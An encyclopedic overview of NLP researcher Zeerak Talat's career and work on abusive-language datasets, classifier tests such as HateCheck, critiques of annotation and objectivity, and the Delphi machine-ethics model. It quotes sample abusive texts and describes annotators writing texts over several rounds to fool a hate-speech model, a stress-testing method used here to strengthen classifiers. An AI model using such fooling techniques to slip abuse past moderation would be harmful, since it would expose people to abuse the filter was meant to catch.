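# Zeerak Talat: career and research, from abusive-language detection to critical NLP

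## Career, posts and collaborators

Zeerak Talat is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing concerned with analysing and producing human language. They work at the University of Edinburgh and published as Zeerak Waseem until 2021. Talat became known as a student for a 2016 paper with Dirk Hovy that gave researchers an early dataset of racist and sexist tweets. They have since increasingly criticised how the field builds and judges such datasets and the software trained on them. Social media companies use such software to help decide which posts stay up. When it makes mistakes, people lose posts that broke no rule or keep receiving abuse that the company had promised to remove.

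### The field and its terms

Content moderation is the process by which a platform decides whether to remove a post, hide it or leave it up. Human moderators cannot read everything that users write, so researchers in abusive-language detection train software to recognise hate speech, harassment and similar text. They usually use a classifier, a model that assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. To build one, they collect posts and ask people to label them, for example as "sexist" or "neither". These labels are called annotation, and the people who supply them are called annotators. Training adjusts the model until its output matches the annotators' labels as closely as possible, and the model then labels posts that no annotator has seen. Because it learns what counts as abuse only from the annotators' labels, it will tend to repeat their mistakes, such as taking a joke between friends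 for an insult.

Researchers commonly report a classifier's success as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are abusive, and a classifier flags 80 posts, 60 of them correctly. Precision is then 60/80, or 0.75, and recall is 60/100, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. Accuracy would be misleading here because a useless program that never flagged anything would still be right about 900 of the 1,000 posts. The F1 score also has a limitation, since it is calculated as if the annotators' labels were always correct.

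Scholars of critical NLP study what such a score leaves out, including the assumptions, politics and social effects of language technology. They draw on the humanities and social sciences, and may ask whose way of speaking the annotators considered normal or who is harmed by a wrong label. On their personal website, Talat places their research between machine learning, media studies, and science and technology studies, the study of scientific and technical work as a social activity.

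### From Copenhagen to Edinburgh

Talat studied computer science at the University of Copenhagen, took a master's degree there in IT and Cognition, and then moved to the University of Sheffield for a PhD. They give no years for the Copenhagen degrees, and no starting date for the doctorate has been found. Kalina Bontcheva supervised the thesis, *It ain’t all good* (2021), which combined experiments on abuse classifiers with a critique of automated moderation. Talat did not deposit it in the university's repository until 20 September 2022.

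By then they had been working in Canada for some time. The Digital Democracies Institute at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia appears on slides for a talk in October 2020, when it was only weeks old. Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, a professor of communication, had launched a research group under a similar name in January 2019 and proposed turning it into an institute with herself as first director. Her proposal, in Simon Fraser University's *Establishment of the Digital Democracies Institute* (2020), went to the university's senate on 15 September 2020. She planned to bring humanities scholars and social scientists together with data scientists to work on online polarisation, abusive language and discriminatory algorithms. Her group had already raised about $3.7 million. Bontcheva was one of the 21 external researchers on her list, and Sheffield's text-engineering group was an academic partner,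 so Talat's doctoral supervisor had formal ties to their next workplace from the start.

Talat describes the Simon Fraser post as a postdoc, but it seems to have begun before the thesis was finished. In November 2021, Talat listed a Simon Fraser affiliation but still used a Sheffield e-mail address on a preprint critiquing a model built to give moral judgments, *A Word on Machine Ethics* by Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021). The latest dated evidence of the post is from October 2022, when Talat gave the institute as their affiliation on *Back to the Future* by Talat and Lauscher (2022).

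Talat was then an independent scholar for a time. *All that Glitters ain’t Gold* (MBZUAI, 2023), the announcement of a talk they gave on 27 April 2023 at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, describes them that way. They had left Simon Fraser by then, if their affiliation from the previous October was current. *Mirages* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) and *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), both from October 2023, list Talat as a member of MBZUAI, so this second postdoc probably began between late April and October 2023.

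MBZUAI's *Towards Ethical NLP* (2024) appears to contradict that dating, because it again introduced Talat as an independent scholar for a talk on 3 April 2024. But a month earlier, Talat had given MBZUAI as their affiliation on *Classist Tools* by Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024), and the biography for the talk opens with the same words as the one from 2023, so the organisers most likely reused an old text. Underline, a platform for recordings of conference talks, has two profiles of Talat. One calls them an independent researcher and names MBZUAI in the same line, and the other calls them a research fellow.

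Talat held the Abu Dhabi post until autumn 2024. On 8 October that year, they lectured on surveillance and authoritarianism at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, where they held a fellowship in the AI & Society Lab. HIIG now lists them as a former fellow, without dates, and still describes them as a research fellow at MBZUAI. Talat moved to the University of Edinburgh in November 2024, according to its Centre for Technomoral Futures.

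Talat is a Chancellor's Fellow in Responsible Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, a rank they compare to assistant professor in the United States. The post is in both the centre and the School of Informatics, where the University of Edinburgh (2025) lists them under the Institute for Language, Cognition and Computation. They lead the Critical Technologies Lab and study whether machine learning can serve a fairer society.

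More recently Talat became a faculty fellow of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded after Google dismissed her as co-lead of its Ethical AI team in December 2020. Neither Talat nor DAIR gives a starting date, but Talat was already at Edinburgh when they wrote that they had "recently joined", which puts the start of the fellowship after November 2024. According to DAIR, Talat is also president of EquiCL, an initiative for a more inclusive NLP research community. Earlier, Talat helped edit the proceedings of the 2019 Workshop on Widening NLP.

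### The change of name

The name on Zeerak Talat's papers changed from Zeerak Waseem between August and November 2021. Several conference papers from that August carry the name Waseem, including a set of tests for hate speech classifiers and a survey of how NLP researchers handle race. *A Word on Machine Ethics* appeared in November under the name Zeerak Talat, as have later papers. Sheffield holds the thesis, *It ain't all good*, under Talat, while the seminar series NLP with Friends announced a talk with the same title by Zeerak Waseem.

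Talat's earlier papers remain under the name they were published with, which makes the work harder to trace. Talat writes that Google Scholar "hates name changes" and warns visitors that looking for their page there will not help. For citation counts, they direct readers to Semantic Scholar, and they link to a petition on the problem. The early datasets are listed under Waseem and most of the later criticism of them under Talat, so a search for either name alone misses part of the work. Another author in the field is also named Zeerak Talat, so a list of publications could confuse the two.

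### The workshop on online abuse

In 2017, while publishing as Waseem, Talat founded a workshop called Abusive Language Online, and they have helped to run it for most of its history. They organised the first meeting with Hovy, Chun and the NLP researcher Joel Tetreault. Chun, who three years later set up the institute that Talat would join, was a professor of new media, an unusual choice for a computing workshop. Later committees also mixed disciplines. Jacqueline Wernimont, a scholar of digital humanities, helped to organise the second meeting in 2018, and Sarah T. Roberts, who studies the working lives of paid content moderators, joined for the third.

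The fourth meeting, in 2020, took the name Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms and did the most to involve people outside universities. Its organisers included Seyi Akiwowo, founder of Glitch, a British charity that campaigns against online abuse. The organisers also held a panel at RightsCon, an international human rights conference, to connect people who work on human rights with people who build detection software. Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Waseem, Akiwowo and Bertie Vidgen then published an account of the discussion, arguing that NLP researchers urgently needed to engage with human rights perspectives. The panel also discussed the wider system of companies, moderators and researchers in which a classifier operates, which competitions based on F1 scores do not cover.

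In 2021 the organisers ran another such contest, a shared task on hateful memes in which several teams built systems for the same data. Entrants had to identify which protected group a meme attacked and what form the attack took. Three teams submitted descriptions of their systems.

Talat was still an organiser at the ninth edition in 2025, alongside Agostina Calabrese, Christine de Kock, Debora Nozza, Flor Miriam Plaza-del-Arco and Francielle Vargas. With de Kock and two others, Talat also contributed a position paper on online radicalisation. The four considered machine learning well suited to studying extremist communities, whose language changes fast and whose members communicate through memes, videos and podcasts as well as text. But they warned researchers against concentrating on prediction.

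### Collaborators

Hovy is Talat's longest-standing collaborator. After the 2016 paper and the first workshop, they published together again in 2024, this time on social class. One paper covers how NLP researchers have neglected class, and the other covers how much worse language software works for speakers of lower status. Amanda Cercas Curry, then at Bocconi University in Milan, was first author of both.

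Between 2020 and 2022 Talat worked most closely with Vidgen, a specialist in online hate. With various co-authors, the two built a dataset on hostility towards East Asian people during the COVID-19 pandemic, collected examples that annotators had written to fool a classifier, and designed diagnostic tests for hate speech models, first in English and then in ten languages. This was the most technical period of Talat's career, but Talat's critical work had already begun by the end of it, so the common account of a dataset builder who later became a critic is oversimplified.

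Su Lin Blodgett, of Microsoft Research, is one of Talat's collaborators in critical NLP. They first published together in 2021, in the survey of race in NLP. In 2024 they published two more papers on related problems, one about what to do when annotators disagree and one about whether people can act on the results of bias measures, which are tests meant to show whether a system treats social groups differently.

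At MBZUAI, Talat worked with new collaborators and on subjects beyond content moderation. Cercas Curry was a lead author of *Mirages*, in which Abercrombie and colleagues argued that chatbot developers should avoid gratuitous humanlike features, such as claims to have feelings or a body. The group observed that developers have a commercial reason to include these features, because people engage more with a system that seems human, but users also risk relying on it too much. Isabelle Augenstein, of the University of Copenhagen, worked with Talat on dual use, which Kaffee and colleagues defined as the malicious reuse of research produced without harmful intent. The group surveyed NLP professionals about the problem and wrote a checklist for them.

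Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, and Arjun Subramonian, of the University of California, Los Angeles, have worked with Talat mainly in large teams. All three contributed to a 2022 paper on the difficulty of measuring bias across languages and to a 2025 dataset of stereotypes in 16 languages, which has more than fifty authors. Subramonian also led a smaller 2024 study with Talat on what NLP researchers mean by "democratizing" AI.

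Talat has also led a project of this size. They and Irene Solaiman, also of Hugging Face, contributed equally to *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat et al., 2023), a guide to the social effects of systems that generate text, images, sound or video. According to the paper, the project began with thirty experts from universities, companies, government and civil society. At one workshop they sorted the possible effects into categories, and at a second they considered whether anyone could evaluate them. Thirty more researchers joined at a conference session in 2023, and the literature reviews took a year. Authorship was optional, and Mitchell, Blodgett and Subramonian chose it, as did employees of OpenAI and Cohere. Talat's critical work has therefore not prevented them from collaborating with people at the companies that build these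 systems.

### The Test-of-Time Award

In July 2026 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in NLP, gave Waseem and Hovy's 2016 paper on hateful tweets a Test-of-Time Award. The society honours up to four papers a year for lasting influence, in principle two from 25 years earlier and two from ten. ACL (2026) chose one paper from 2001 and three from 2016. One of the other 2016 papers described a method of splitting rare words into smaller units, which developers of large language models still use, and the other described SQuAD, a large collection of reading-comprehension questions. Waseem and Hovy's six-page paper was the only winner from a student workshop. They had presented it in San Diego, where the society also announced the award.

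The University of Edinburgh (2026) credited the paper with helping to introduce research on hate speech and online harms to NLP. The university has an interest in praising its own staff, but the society's committee chose the paper independently. The university's notice lists Hovy at the "University of Milan", almost certainly a mistake for Bocconi, a separate university in that city and the affiliation he gave in *Classist Tools*. Talat told the university that they were pleased by the award itself and by the signal that "early work by students can have a large impact on our field".

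## Datasets and classifier experiments on online abuse

Talat was a student in Copenhagen when they and Hovy built the dataset that later won the Test-of-Time Award. At the time, researchers had little labelled hate speech and no general definition of it. In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) provided a list of criteria for identifying hate speech and more than 16,000 labelled tweets, which they used to test which kinds of information help a classifier most.

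### Building the 2016 dataset

Waseem and Hovy first searched Twitter by hand for common slurs and other terms used about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. They noted which words kept appearing in hateful tweets and settled on 17 search terms. These included insults such as "feminazi", ordinary or political words such as "immigrant" and "notallmen", and "MKR", short for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian television show whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. They collected 136,052 tweets over two months and labelled 16,914 of them. They wanted harmless tweets that contained the same words as hateful ones, so that a classifier could not succeed by spotting the words alone.

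They judged a tweet offensive if it met any of eleven criteria:

1. It uses a racial or sexist slur.
2. It attacks a minority.
3. It tries to silence a minority.
4. It criticises a minority without a well-founded argument.
5. It promotes hate speech or violent crime without directly using it.
6. It criticises a minority by means of a straw man.
7. It grossly misrepresents the truth, or uses unfounded claims to distort views of a minority.
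8. It supports a problematic hashtag, such as #BanIslam.
9. It negatively stereotypes a minority.
10. It defends xenophobia or sexism.
11. It is ambiguous, concerns a topic covered by the other criteria, and comes from an account with an offensive screen name.

Waseem and Hovy based some of the criteria on what they called common sense. They derived others from Peggy McIntosh's writing on white privilege, which lists everyday advantages of being white, such as safety and being sure of an audience. They treated denying these advantages to a minority as oppression, so silencing a minority, for example, is a way of oppressing it. The list is more specific than an instruction to find hate speech, but the fourth criterion still requires annotators to decide which arguments are well founded.

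Waseem and Hovy labelled 3,383 tweets as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither. They then asked a 25-year-old gender studies student, whom they described as a "non-activist feminist", to review the labels. They reported a kappa of 0.84. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction is large here because most tweets fall into one category. Two people assigning labels at random, in the proportions of the finished dataset, would still agree on about 52% of tweets. On that basis, a kappa of 0.84 corresponds to agreement on roughly 92%.

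That agreement is high for this kind of work, though a reviewer who checks existing labels may agree more readily than one who starts from nothing. Sexism accounted for 85% of the disagreements, and in 98% of her changes the reviewer replaced a label with "neither". For instance, Waseem and Hovy had labelled a complaint about "horrible #lemontarts" on the cooking show as sexist, and she disagreed. *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection* (2022), which Talat co-wrote with Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues, criticises the habit of treating agreement as a measure of a dataset's quality.

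### Character n-grams and the first scores

For the experiments, Waseem and Hovy used logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature of a text a weight and adds up the weights. Character n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive characters, worked best as features. The word "sexist" contains three runs of four characters: "sexi", "exis" and "xist". Word n-grams are runs of whole words. A classifier that uses only the whole word "sexist" finds no match in "sexists" or "sexisst", but one that uses character n-grams still matches several pieces.

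Character n-grams reached an F1 score of 73.89 out of 100, and word n-grams reached 64.58. Adding the user's gender raised the character n-gram score to 73.93, and adding location as well lowered it to 73.62. Waseem and Hovy described gender as the only demographic information that helped, but the gain of 0.04 points was not statistically significant. The test was also weak because they guessed gender from names and other profile clues and could not identify it for almost half of the users.

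A classifier could score well on the paper's dataset by recognising a television show, a religion or a few people's habits of writing. Nine users had written all 1,972 racist tweets. The classifier's strongest indicators of sexism included "kat", part of a *My Kitchen Rules* contestant's name, and fragments of the word "sexist". Its strongest indicators of racism were mostly fragments of "Islam" and "Muslim". Waseem and Hovy acknowledged that their sampling had shaped these lists of indicators.

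### Did the classifiers learn abuse?

Other researchers soon reported F1 scores above 90 on the same tweets. In 2019 two groups examined why the dataset seemed so easy to classify. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer found that a single account had posted 99% of the racist tweets and that two accounts had posted more than 70% of the sexist ones. Many of the sexist tweets were about women as football commentators, so the words "football" and "announcer" were strongly associated with abuse in the dataset.

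Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and tested it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier labelled 70% of them abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were. When they removed 25 words unrelated to abuse from the original data, the F1 score fell from 80.5 to 74.7. When they tested the classifier on five other datasets, it scored between 53 and 62.

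Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, re-examined two systems whose developers had reported F1 scores of 93 and 94. Both teams had mistakenly let information from the test tweets leak into training. One had used the whole dataset to compute its features. The other had copied the hateful tweets several times before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. Correcting the mistakes lowered the scores to 73 and 80.

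Arango and colleagues then divided the tweets so that no author appeared in both the training and the test data, and the scores dropped to 44 and 35. They also calculated that a program would get an F1 score of 87 just by labelling one of the two most prolific hateful accounts sexist, the other racist, and everyone else harmless.

They partly remedied the problem by limiting each author to 250 tweets per category and adding hateful tweets from another dataset. On a third dataset, the two systems' F1 scores for hateful tweets rose from about 21 to 53 and 62, even though the new training set was half as large. Some of that gain may come from the added tweets rather than the limit on tweets per author.

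These findings undermine the high scores more than they undermine the original paper, which disclosed that nine users wrote the tweets labelled racist and listed all the search terms. Wiegand and colleagues said that Waseem and Hovy's careful documentation had made their own investigation possible. Later researchers had used the tweets as a general benchmark without checking who wrote them.

### Which words count, and who decides

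Another objection concerned the labels. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, argued that Waseem and Hovy, among others, had conflated hate speech with language that is merely offensive. Offensive terms are not always hateful, for example when people quote rap lyrics or when some African Americans use a version of a racial slur in everyday conversation. Davidson and his co-authors collected tweets containing terms from a hate-speech list and asked paid online workers to label them as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The majority label was hate speech for only 5% of the tweets and offensive language for 76%.

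Their classifier had an overall F1 score of 0.90, but even with the extra category it missed almost 40% of the hate speech, and fewer than half of the tweets it flagged as hate speech were hate speech. The workers also tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive. The distinction was meant to protect harmless speech, but it put much of the sexism that Waseem and Hovy had tried to capture into a less serious category.

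That same year, Talat, Davidson and colleagues worked on the problem of definitions in *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem et al., 2017). They observed that some messages counted as hate speech in one dataset and only as offensive in another. They proposed that researchers classify abusive text by whether it targets a particular person or a whole group, and by whether the abuse is explicit or depends on context. These two distinctions give four types, shown here with examples they took from earlier studies.

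| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Directed at an individual | "Go kill yourself" | "Hey Brendan, you look gorgeous today. What beauty salon did you visit?" |
| Generalised to a group | A post that uses a racist slur and asks who cares about another death | "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" |

A list of words may catch much explicit abuse, but it will miss implicit abuse that relies on sarcasm or code words, such as "skypes", which some forums use in place of a slur against Jews. Waseem and colleagues recommended using annotators with relevant knowledge to label implicit abuse. They expected annotators to agree more easily about directed abuse, because it has an identifiable victim. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) still describes a lack of consensus on categories, which leads models trained on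 different datasets to give inconsistent answers.

Talat had already studied the choice of annotators in a second 2016 paper, *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, published under the name Waseem. It compared labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with labels from crowdworkers, people recruited online for small paid tasks. The dataset contained 6,909 tweets, including 2,876 relabeled from the first dataset, and added a category for tweets that were both racist and sexist. Talat and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that expert annotators tend to classify abuse more accurately.

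Such accuracy did not remove racial bias. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including both of Talat's. They then tested the classifiers on tweets by users whose language resembled either African-American English or the English of white Americans. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's labels called 8.3% of the first group's tweets sexist and 4.8% of the second group's, a ratio of 1.7. The one trained on the activists' labels had lower rates, 2.3% and 1.2%, but a slightly higher ratio of almost 2. The largest gap came from the classifier trained on Davidson's own 2017 dataset, which flagged the first group's tweets as hateful or offensive about 2.6 times as often as the second group's.

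The two groups may really differ in how often they use sexist or offensive language, which weakens the comparison. To allow for this, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber also compared only tweets that contained the same charged word. Most of the gaps became smaller but remained, and a few disappeared or reversed. The evidence is strong enough to support their warning against using such datasets to punish users, because this would probably harm people whom moderation is supposed to protect. The results also mean that recruiting activists as annotators is not a sufficient safeguard.

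### The thesis experiments

In their doctoral thesis, finished in May 2021, Talat tried two ways of making classifiers depend less on particular words. The first used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary that psychologists developed to sort words into categories such as emotions and parts of speech. Talat replaced every word in a text with its LIWC categories, so "hate" might become a marker of negative emotion and anger. This reduced the vocabulary from tens or hundreds of thousands of words to a few hundred combinations of categories, which gave a classifier less opportunity to memorise a name or a hashtag.

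Talat trained simple linear models and small neural networks on five datasets, then tested each model on unseen texts from its own dataset and on the other four. With LIWC, the vocabulary and the models shrank by up to 98%. The LIWC models performed about as well on their own datasets as models trained on the actual words, and sometimes did better on the other datasets. The thesis's abstract reports improvements on both kinds of data, but its chapter on LIWC also describes a "negligible reduction" in performance. The safer conclusion is that most of the vocabulary contributed little, and that removing it greatly reduced the computation needed for training without reliably improving performance.

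Talat also acknowledged the method's drawbacks. The dictionary draws mainly on white American English, so spellings from other dialects often count as unknown words. This may reduce false alarms about African-American English, but it could also hide abuse written in dialects the dictionary does not cover.

The second approach was multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks at once and shares part of what it learns between them. Talat trained models to detect abuse alongside related tasks such as recognising sarcasm. Training on sarcasm might help a model recognise a compliment that is really an insult, like the one to Brendan. Talat hoped that this would bring the speaker's intention into the classification, and found that various additional tasks could improve the results. The improvement may not come from detecting intention, however, since additional data can help for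 other reasons.

### HateCheck

By then Talat was also working on how classifiers are tested. Researchers usually hold back part of a dataset and use it to judge the finished classifier. If one account wrote nearly all the racist tweets, its tweets will dominate the held-back part too, and a classifier can score well by recognising that account. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which Talat co-authored, provides a separate set of short English texts, written to check particular abilities one at a time.

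HateCheck tests classifiers on abilities chosen after a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. It has 29 tests and 3,728 cases. Eighteen tests contain different forms of hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberately misspelt insults. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones. One of these covers negation, with sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die", which a classifier that reacts to "Muslim" and "die" will wrongly flag.

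Röttger and colleagues tested four systems. Two were versions of BERT, a pre-trained language model. They had trained one on Davidson's 2017 dataset and the other on a larger Twitter dataset by Founta and colleagues. The other two were commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of cases that each system classified correctly.

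| Type of text | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Negated hate (harmless) | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Criticism that quotes hate (harmless) | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs (harmless) | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| All 29 tests | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

Perspective did best overall but misclassified almost every negated sentence. SiftNinja did well on these sentences only because it labelled nearly everything harmless, including 91% of the hateful cases. A platform relying on a classifier that made errors like Perspective's would remove posts by people objecting to abuse, a problem the interviewees had complained about.

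The BERT model trained on Davidson's data correctly classified only 35% of the cases that mentioned women, compared with around 70% for each of the other groups. The labels probably caused this gap. Davidson's annotators had tended to label sexism as offensive rather than hateful, and Röttger and colleagues counted "offensive" as "not hateful" when they trained the model.

HateCheck can reveal a classifier's weaknesses, but a good result does not prove that the classifier will work well on real posts. Its labels are unusually clear (ten trained annotators reached a kappa of 0.93) partly because its designers left out types of text on which people disagree, including humour. It also contains only single messages, so it cannot test whether a classifier detects abuse that depends on a conversation.

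### Training on the hardest examples

Vidgen and Talat also used people's skill at finding a model's weaknesses to produce better training data. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) started with a model trained on nearly 469,000 texts from 11 existing datasets. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators wrote texts to fool it. After each round, the team added the new examples to the training data and trained a new model, which the annotators then tried to fool.

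From the second round on, annotators created half of the entries by changing earlier ones just enough to reverse the label. They might turn an attack on Muslims into the statement that Muslims are not a threat to the UK, or redirect an insult from Black people to the local council. The finished dataset has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

In the first round, 54.7% of the entries fooled the model. The share fell to 34.3% in the second round and 27.8% in the third, and ended at 27.7%. The models may still have been improving when the share levelled off, because the annotators were becoming more skilled. Subtle hostility remained much harder to detect than threats. Annotators agreed less about the labels in the last two rounds, when they took inspiration from real hateful material.

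Vidgen and colleagues ran into a problem similar to the one in the 2016 dataset. A model that had done well in the second round did much worse on texts by annotators whose work was not in its training data. The team therefore reserved about half of each test set for texts by such annotators.

Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. Part of this gain may come from overlap between the two projects, since the second-round annotators had instructions to target many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests. The final model reached an F1 score of only 76 on the hardest of the team's own test sets.

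### Ten languages and newer models

Röttger, Talat and others extended the tests beyond English in *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022). Native-speaking experts wrote 36,582 cases for ten languages. Each language has 27 tests, except Mandarin, which has 25. The researchers dropped the English tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent, and they redesigned the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. As a result, the multilingual version does not check for one of the most serious failures found in English.

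The scores from 2020 and 2021 are now mainly of historical interest. They come from models far smaller than today's large language models, and even then a model trained on suitable examples could pass nearly all of the English tests. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) later applied the multilingual tests to a general-purpose chatbot. A high score from a newer model would need careful interpretation, because Röttger and colleagues published the English cases and their labels online, where developers may have collected them as training text.

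## Arguments about objectivity, annotators and machine ethics

While building tests and training data for classifiers, Talat also argued that no dataset can be neutral. *Disembodied Machine Learning* (Waseem, Lulz and colleagues, 2021) takes this argument from Donna Haraway, a feminist scholar of science. Haraway wrote in 1988 that knowledge is always situated, meaning that people know things from a particular body, history and place in society. Haraway used the term "God trick" for claiming to be objective, which denies that one has such a position and so presents one group's view as everybody's.

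Waseem and colleagues applied this to the racial slur that some African Americans use in everyday conversation. Labeling every use of the word abusive suits people who know it only as an insult, often white people, even though the annotator may think the rule is neutral.

### Where subjectivity enters

Designers bring their own position to a system when they choose its task and methods and apply them to other people's text. Waseem and colleagues thought that a more diverse team might notice more discriminatory results, but that diversity alone would not make the team examine its own assumptions.

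The choice of data sources, samples, instructions and annotators adds more subjectivity. Translation systems, for instance, have tended to turn the English word "doctor" into the masculine German "Arzt" and "nurse" into the feminine "Krankenschwester", although neither English word specifies a gender. Even sorting words into nouns, verbs and other classes depends on a theory of grammar. Linguists based the standard English classes on particular kinds of English, and these classes fit slang and dialects less well.

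Developers also make choices when they design the model. A model that gives a word the same meaning everywhere will favour its most common use, while one that uses the surrounding text is more likely to distinguish a reclaimed slur from an insult. Either way, the model can represent only what its training data contains. Waseem and colleagues therefore doubted that developers could make an unjust model fair by adding more data, unless the developers also asked whose language and experience the data represented.

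### What debiasing can do

Debiasing means changing a model or its data to reduce differences in how the model treats social groups. Waseem and colleagues concluded that such methods "only correct for a fraction of biases". They objected to treating bias as a finite quantity that engineers can isolate and minimise.

The premise is more convincing than the conclusion. If every dataset reflects somebody's choices, no method will produce a neutral one. But a classifier that flags African-American English twice as often as other English does a specific harm, and engineers can narrow that gap without claiming to be objective. The word "fraction" is awkward because a fraction needs a total, and Waseem and colleagues deny that bias has one. Their conclusion works better as a point about measurement, since engineers correct the differences they thought to measure and others remain. Waseem and colleagues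 cited a study of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, in which researchers reconstructed gender associations from traces left after others had "debiased" the embeddings.

A defender of debiasing could point to Delphi, a model that returned moral judgments and that Talat later criticised. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) tested it on about 8,000 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property", made by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups. Delphi disagreed with 1.30% of them. The team then retrained it with 200,000 extra answers to users' questions, many about race, gender and other identities, and the rate fell to 0.68%. For groups such as poor and homeless people it fell from 6.07% to 2.02%, but for religious groups it rose slightly. The test covered only the groups and rights on the team's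 list, as Waseem and colleagues would have predicted, but it shows that retraining can roughly halve a measured bias.

In their thesis, Talat applied similar reasoning to content moderation. They described it as a filter that keeps a platform sanitised, and argued that automated systems protect some people while harming others, often those who are already marginalised. The racial gaps that Davidson and his co-authors measured support this, but they show only who is harmed by false alarms. A platform without moderation also favours some people over others, since the targets of abuse may stop posting. Talat's claim is therefore a reason to ask who is harmed by each kind of mistake, but a weak reason to stop moderating. Talat evidently did not conclude that moderation should stop, since they spent much of the thesis trying to improve classifiers.

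### When annotators disagree

If no annotator is neutral, researchers must decide what to do when annotators disagree. Usually they keep the majority label and discard the others. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, a 2024 position paper by Eve Fleisig, Blodgett, Dan Klein and Talat, examines the alternative of treating disagreement as information. Suppose three of ten annotators call a post abusive. They may have been careless, or the instructions may have been unclear. They may also belong to the group under attack and recognise an insult that the other seven missed. A majority vote would label the post as not abusive whichever explanation is correct.

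Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat argued that this approach has limits in *Subjective Isms?*, published the same year. Treating every annotator's view as valid can suit a task such as judging whether a review sounds positive, but in hate speech research, they argued, it treats every position on racism or sexism as equally valid. They attributed this mistake partly to confusing hate with offence. Whether a remark offends depends on who hears it, but they wanted researchers to base their definition of hate on theory.

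The two papers are consistent, because recording a view does not require accepting it. A researcher can learn from annotators who see nothing wrong with a sexist joke and still label the joke sexist. Talat had similarly assumed that knowledge of the subject mattered when they compared activists' labels with crowdworkers' in 2016. Someone must still write the definition, and by the reasoning of *Disembodied Machine Learning* that person has a position too. Publishing the definition at least lets others dispute it.

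### Delphi and its training data

With Delphi, the question of whose judgment counts extended far beyond hate speech. The Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021 as a website where anyone could describe a situation and receive a verdict. The site returned "It's wrong" for "killing a bear" and "It's okay" for "killing a bear to save your child".

Delphi's developers had trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgments from crowdworkers. Much of the material came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a person's judgment *j*. Training on such pairs typically minimises the sum of −log *p*(*j* | *s*), which makes the annotators' answers as probable as possible under the model. Delphi did well by this standard, matching people's judgments on 92.8% of new examples.

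Talat and colleagues responded in November 2021 with the preprint *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They pointed out that even a perfect model of this kind would only mimic the people who supplied the data. The preprint was mainly about Delphi. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix et al., 2022), the version they presented at the NAACL conference in July 2022, used Delphi as a case study and rejected the whole task of computing moral judgments from text. They extended the criticism to Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who had trained models to follow particular schools of ethics. In the preprint they wrote that moral judgments have no inherent usefulness without a way to hold the judge to account, and in 2022 they added that such judgments are dangerous.

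Both versions criticise the training data for mixing moral judgments with other kinds. Delphi returned "It's bad" for drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly unethical. It returned "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon, which is a matter of religious rules. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) later defended collecting a broad range of judgments, citing psychologists who see no coherent distinction between moral rules and social conventions.

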